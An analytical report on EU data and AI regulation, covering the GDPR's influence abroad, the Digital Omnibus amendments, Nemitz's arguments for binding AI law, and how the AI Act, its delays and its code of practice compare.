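More than 160 countries now have a data privacy law, according to a 2023 count that Berggren cites. Many of these laws are older than the GDPR, so the count is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. Canada's main federal privacy law, which Berggren describes as similar, dates from 2000. More specifically, over 60 countries outside the EU have copied or paralleled the GDPR's "adequacy" system, in which a government checks whether another country protects data well enough before letting data go there freely.

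Countries may also follow the EU because they need its market, whatever they think of its rules. Berggren notes that companies and governments have deliberately left out parts of the GDPR. He expects the EU's influence to fade as its share of the world economy shrinks. He concludes that the EU gained some regulatory influence at the expense of its own trade and productivity, and he recommends revising the law.

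ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, goes much further in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026), calling the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". Its best argument is that the hope of an adequacy decision, the European Commission's recognition of a country's data protection, gives governments a reason to copy the GDPR, yet India, Kenya and South Africa adopted GDPR-style rules without getting one. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later held it up as a model. ITIF counted only two recognised countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay.

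ITIF's evidence of economic damage is less convincing. The think tank cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's output between 2013 and 2018 to growing restrictions on data, but the GDPR only began to apply in 2018. ITIF also blames the GDPR for "data localisation" (rules that keep data inside a country), although the GDPR allows data to leave the EU under certain conditions. Nor do these figures measure the cost of a European-style regulator, which Kenya and its neighbours may well struggle to pay for.

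### The Digital Omnibus

While other countries were copying the GDPR, the Commission decided to loosen it. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that it said would save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on the data part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), after dropping or rewriting much of the proposal.

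| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information is personal only for an organisation that can realistically identify the person | Keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data |
| AI | Recognises "legitimate interest" as a ground for using personal data in AI | Keeps this, with changes |
| Cookies | Moves the consent rules into the GDPR | Leaves them in the older ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions |
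| Reporting security incidents | One EU portal | National portals |

The change to the definition would have mattered most for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. A hospital might send such records to a research company and keep the key to the codes. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company unless it had a realistic way to identify the patients. The Commission said it was following recent rulings of the Court of Justice. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied that the new wording went further than the rulings and would encourage companies to look for loopholes. The Council had removed the new wording from its draft by February 2026, according to a leaked text described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

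The Council changed its position on the Commission's new article about AI. In April it rejected the article outright in a draft, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. The article was still missing in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and the October text includes a version of the article, Article 88bis.

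*The Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the Commission's version by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, says the GDPR's other duties would still apply to AI training, including transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. On that reading, the article would change little, because, as Il Sole 24 Ore points out, companies could already use this ground for AI.

noyb's *AI* (2026) reads the Council's text very differently. It says that the article would presume that an AI company's interests prevail, even over those of people who have never been its customers, and for data they entered decades ago. It also says that the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, apply already. If noyb is right, people would have to object one by one, often without knowing that a company holds their data. Nemitz belongs to noyb's assembly, but this is the group's statement and not his.

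Irish ministers defend the package as a way to cut costs without lowering standards. Thomas Byrne, the minister for European affairs, said it would "boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, wanted more, and its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* criticised the Council's earlier retreat from simplifying the GDPR as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

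EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that retreat in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still urged legislators to reject the whole package. Schrems argues that the AI article would mainly help large American companies, which have the most data and the money to exploit it. The two European data protection bodies took a middle position and were willing to accept the AI ground if the law included safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

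When the Council announced its position, Parliament had still to agree its own, and talks between them cannot begin until it does.

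## Why does Nemitz want AI law built like the GDPR, and how far does the AI Act follow him?

Nemitz wants binding law for AI because a few powerful companies control its development and nobody can enforce the ethics codes they prefer. He regards the GDPR as the first law on AI and would extend its main tools to AI that uses no personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes much of what he asked for, but often applies it to fewer cases than he wanted. The EU has also postponed some of the most important duties to December 2027 or later. The Act gives individuals less power than the GDPR does, so he expects that the GDPR will matter more for AI for a long time.

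### The case for law over ethics

Nemitz began his 2018 paper with the power of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. They dominated the commercial development of AI, held detailed profiles of individuals, and had the money to buy promising start-ups and to support politics, journalism and research. Voters and candidates depended on their services. Nemitz argued that critics must consider these sources of power together, because the same companies shape both the technology and the debate about regulating it.

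By the end of 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield had counted ten ethics codes for AI. Parliaments don't vote on such codes, and authorities can't punish companies for breaking them. Nemitz, who sat on the German government's Data Ethics Commission, thought they could give legislators ideas and encourage companies to do more than the law requires. But he accused companies of financing ethics projects to delay legislation.

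Nemitz used "essentiality" to decide which matters need a law. Under this constitutional principle, parliament itself must settle anything that affects fundamental rights or is important to the state. He thought legislators should then check whether existing law already solves the problem, and write new law only if it does not. The GDPR covered AI that processes personal data, which is why he called it "the first piece of legislation for AI". He was also optimistic about the EU's rules on discrimination and consumer protection. But no law required a machine taking part in a political discussion to identify itself, so he wanted a new law to require it.

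Nemitz also proposed compulsory impact assessments at three levels. Parliaments would assess a new technology, ideally before its deployment, and decide what legislation it needed. Developers and users of AI would assess its effects on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights before its release. Individuals would have a right to an explanation of how an AI system works and how it affects them, even if it uses no personal data. As under the GDPR, public authorities would check the developers' and users' assessments and impose deterrent fines. He added that no public authority should use a system whose decisions nobody can explain, because authorities have to give reasons for what they do.

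The argument from corporate power supports regulation in general better than it supports the GDPR's design. Nemitz noted that binding law can suit dominant companies, which are well placed to influence it and can use it to hold back new competitors. The app-store study by Janßen and colleagues suggests that this harm is real. If concentrated power is the main danger, competition law is a more direct remedy than paperwork that large legal departments can easily handle. The argument from essentiality is stronger, because people need protection from small companies and public authorities too. Nemitz restated his case in FEPS's *No reason for AI and GAFAM to escape democratic oversight* (2019), and in 2026 he co-wrote a book on protecting free society from "AI dictatorship".

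### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its use is. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it bans nine practices, including social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure rules, and most other AI is subject to hardly any rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

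| Nemitz's proposal in 2018 | AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Parliaments assess new technologies | No equivalent duty | – |
| Developers assess effects on democracy and rights | Providers of high-risk systems manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Users of AI do the same | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | December 2027 |
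| Machines identify themselves | Chatbots must do so unless it is obvious (Article 50) | August 2026 |
| People can demand an explanation | They can if a listed high-risk system contributed to a significant decision (Article 86) | August 2026, at least on paper |
| Deterrent fines | Up to 7% of turnover for banned practices, 3% for most other breaches (Articles 99 and 101) | August 2025; August 2026 for general-purpose models |

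Article 27 of the AI Act is close to what Nemitz proposed for users of AI. Before a city uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, it will have to describe which groups the system could harm, how staff will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to the supervising authority. Banks that use AI to check creditworthiness and companies that use it to price life or health insurance have the same duty. Most private employers do not, although hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The assessment does not have to cover democracy or the rule of law.

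The penalties for skipping this assessment are also uncertain. The Act's list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum fine includes a deployer's other duties but not Article 27, so each member state sets its own penalty. Public bodies will do most of these assessments, and each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, allows the Commission's AI Office to fine breaches outside the list, but the Office supervises deployers only if they or their corporate group also made the system.

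The same amendment lets deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, which avoids duplication where the two assessments overlap. But EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that treats fundamental rights as only a matter of data protection. A benefits system, for example, could handle personal data properly and still wrongly refuse people money.

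Nemitz wanted machines to identify themselves, and Article 50 of the AI Act largely requires this, including outside politics. It also requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that other software can detect. But Nemitz wanted to hold the large platforms responsible for undisclosed machine speech on their services, while Article 50 puts its duties on those who provide or use the AI.

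The AI Act's maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher. This exceeds the GDPR's 4% but applies only to banned practices. For breaching most other duties, a large company risks a fine of up to 3% or 15 million euros, less than the GDPR's maximum for breaching its basic principles. Article 100 lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine the EU's own institutions, but only up to 1.5 million euros.

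### A product safety law

The GDPR starts from the rights of the person whose data is being used, while the AI Act's high-risk rules come from product safety law, which governs goods such as toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must control its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and enable people to oversee it. The provider then declares that the system meets these requirements, and monitors it in use. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need approval from an outside body.

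There is a good case for this structure. Checks before sale can protect people who never discover a reason to complain. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely knows that software sorted the applications, let alone that it was biased. The European Commission argues that existing law is insufficient partly because people cannot always find out why an AI system reached a result. The checks also put duties on the developer, who can fix the system, whereas the GDPR's main duties usually fall on the employer or bank that bought it. They also cover AI that uses no personal data, such as software that helps to run a power grid.

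Nemitz had suggested that AI, like medicines, might need testing and approval before sale and monitoring throughout its life. The AI Act departs from this mainly by letting most providers certify themselves. It also leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which private European standards bodies write. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Letting standards bodies decide how to measure a system's accuracy is efficient, but letting them decide how much bias is acceptable in hiring software fits badly with the principle of essentiality.

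Individuals have weaker remedies under the AI Act than under the GDPR, which lets them sue for compensation and take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the supervising authority, which must take the complaint into account, but the Act creates no right to compensation. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over some breaches of the Act. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover harm caused by software, such as injury or damaged property, but not discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

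### The delayed duties

The July 2026 amendment postponed the core rules for high-risk AI. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The delay covers the Article 27 assessment. The Article 86 right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it probably has no effect for now, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that classify systems do not apply yet.

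The original bans have applied since February 2025. A new ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of Article 50 took effect on schedule in August 2026, although providers of older systems had until December to start marking synthetic content.

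The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The GDPR avoided this weakness of the product safety approach. Its general terms took effect on schedule in 2018, and authorities and courts worked out the details afterwards, which left companies uncertain for years.

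*AI Omnibus*, by the civil liberties group ECNL, predicts that providers will rush systems that fall short of the rules to market before the new deadline. The amended Act gives them a reason to, because a provider that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2030. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed the rules instead of fixing them.

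### The dispute over the code of practice

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, so providers can use the voluntary code of practice instead. Thirteen experts led its drafting from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. They thought officials had begun to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies bargain for weaker rules by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to give way. If companies refused to sign, it could use its power to approve the code for the whole EU, possibly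 in a stricter version.

Their complaint about unequal access has merit, because other participants could not answer objections to a draft they had not seen. But the Act itself gives model providers a special role, since it lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up the code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

The companies objected to the code's content as well. Meta said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google feared it would depart from EU copyright law, slow product approvals and expose trade secrets. European companies resisted too. Nemitz and Oueslati had quoted Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, as saying that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. Days later Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

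Despite the threatened boycott, most of the leading companies signed the code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Google's conduct fits the pattern of "complain, then comply". The safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires providers to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks to fundamental rights and society, but have more discretion over which to examine in depth. The code therefore covers threats to democracy, which concern Nemitz, less firmly than catastrophic accidents and attacks.

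The EU has since removed the power that Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to use. Under the July 2026 amendment, the Commission still assesses whether the code is adequate but can no longer approve it by a formal legal act. The EU cited the code's "limited legal effect". Providers that sign the code can use it to show how they comply, but they are not presumed to comply just because they signed. The binding duties remain, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them, whether or not they signed.

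### Will the GDPR remain the more relevant law?

In January 2025 Nemitz told Ueberschlag that the GDPR would remain more relevant to AI than the AI Act "for a long time", especially because individuals can invoke it directly. He said it was unclear whether the AI Act let them sue a company or authority that broke it. The delay and a Court of Justice ruling a month after the interview was published have since strengthened his case.

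The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. She asked how the check had produced this result. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

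This right is stronger than the one Article 86 currently offers. It also counters a claim that Nemitz criticised companies for making in 2018, that nobody could explain AI decisions. Its main limit is that it covers only automated decisions. Article 86 will also cover decisions in which a person used the AI's output, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Yet the customer's experience also supports his 2018 view that rights achieve little without public enforcement. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself, and a court had confirmed in 2019 that the company had broken the law. The city of Vienna refused her request to enforce that decision, although the company had told her nothing more. She needed a ruling from the EU's highest court to establish what she was entitled to, and few people would persist for so long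 in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

Public enforcement against AI companies has had mixed results. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month, then restored it with clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of 15 million euros. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, informed people poorly, failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age checks. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Because the order changed the product within weeks and the fine was annulled, the case supports Nemitz's advice to use orders as well as fines. It also shows that regulators could apply the GDPR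 to generative AI before the AI Act existed.

Nemitz also suggested a way for individuals to act on breaches of the AI Act. He told Ueberschlag it was "legally inconceivable" that data processing could be lawful under the GDPR if it did not fully comply with the AI Act. People could then use their GDPR rights against a company whose data processing broke the AI Act.

His suggestion probably goes too far. In a 2023 case about a German asylum file, the Court of Justice held that failing to keep the records required by the GDPR does not in itself make the processing unlawful or give the person a right to have the data erased. If breaching the GDPR's own record-keeping rules does not make processing unlawful, a gap in the technical documents required by the AI Act is unlikely to. His suggestion works better for banned practices. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" must have a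 lawful interest, and it can hardly have one in a form of social scoring that the EU prohibits.

In the same interview, Nemitz said that companies like Meta and Alphabet compile profiles with thousands of details about a person's beliefs and desires. He called these profiles incompatible with democracy and wanted authorities to eliminate them by enforcing the GDPR more strictly. He accepted that this might not be enough, in which case he wanted a new law that banned them outright, like the prohibitions at the start of the AI Act.
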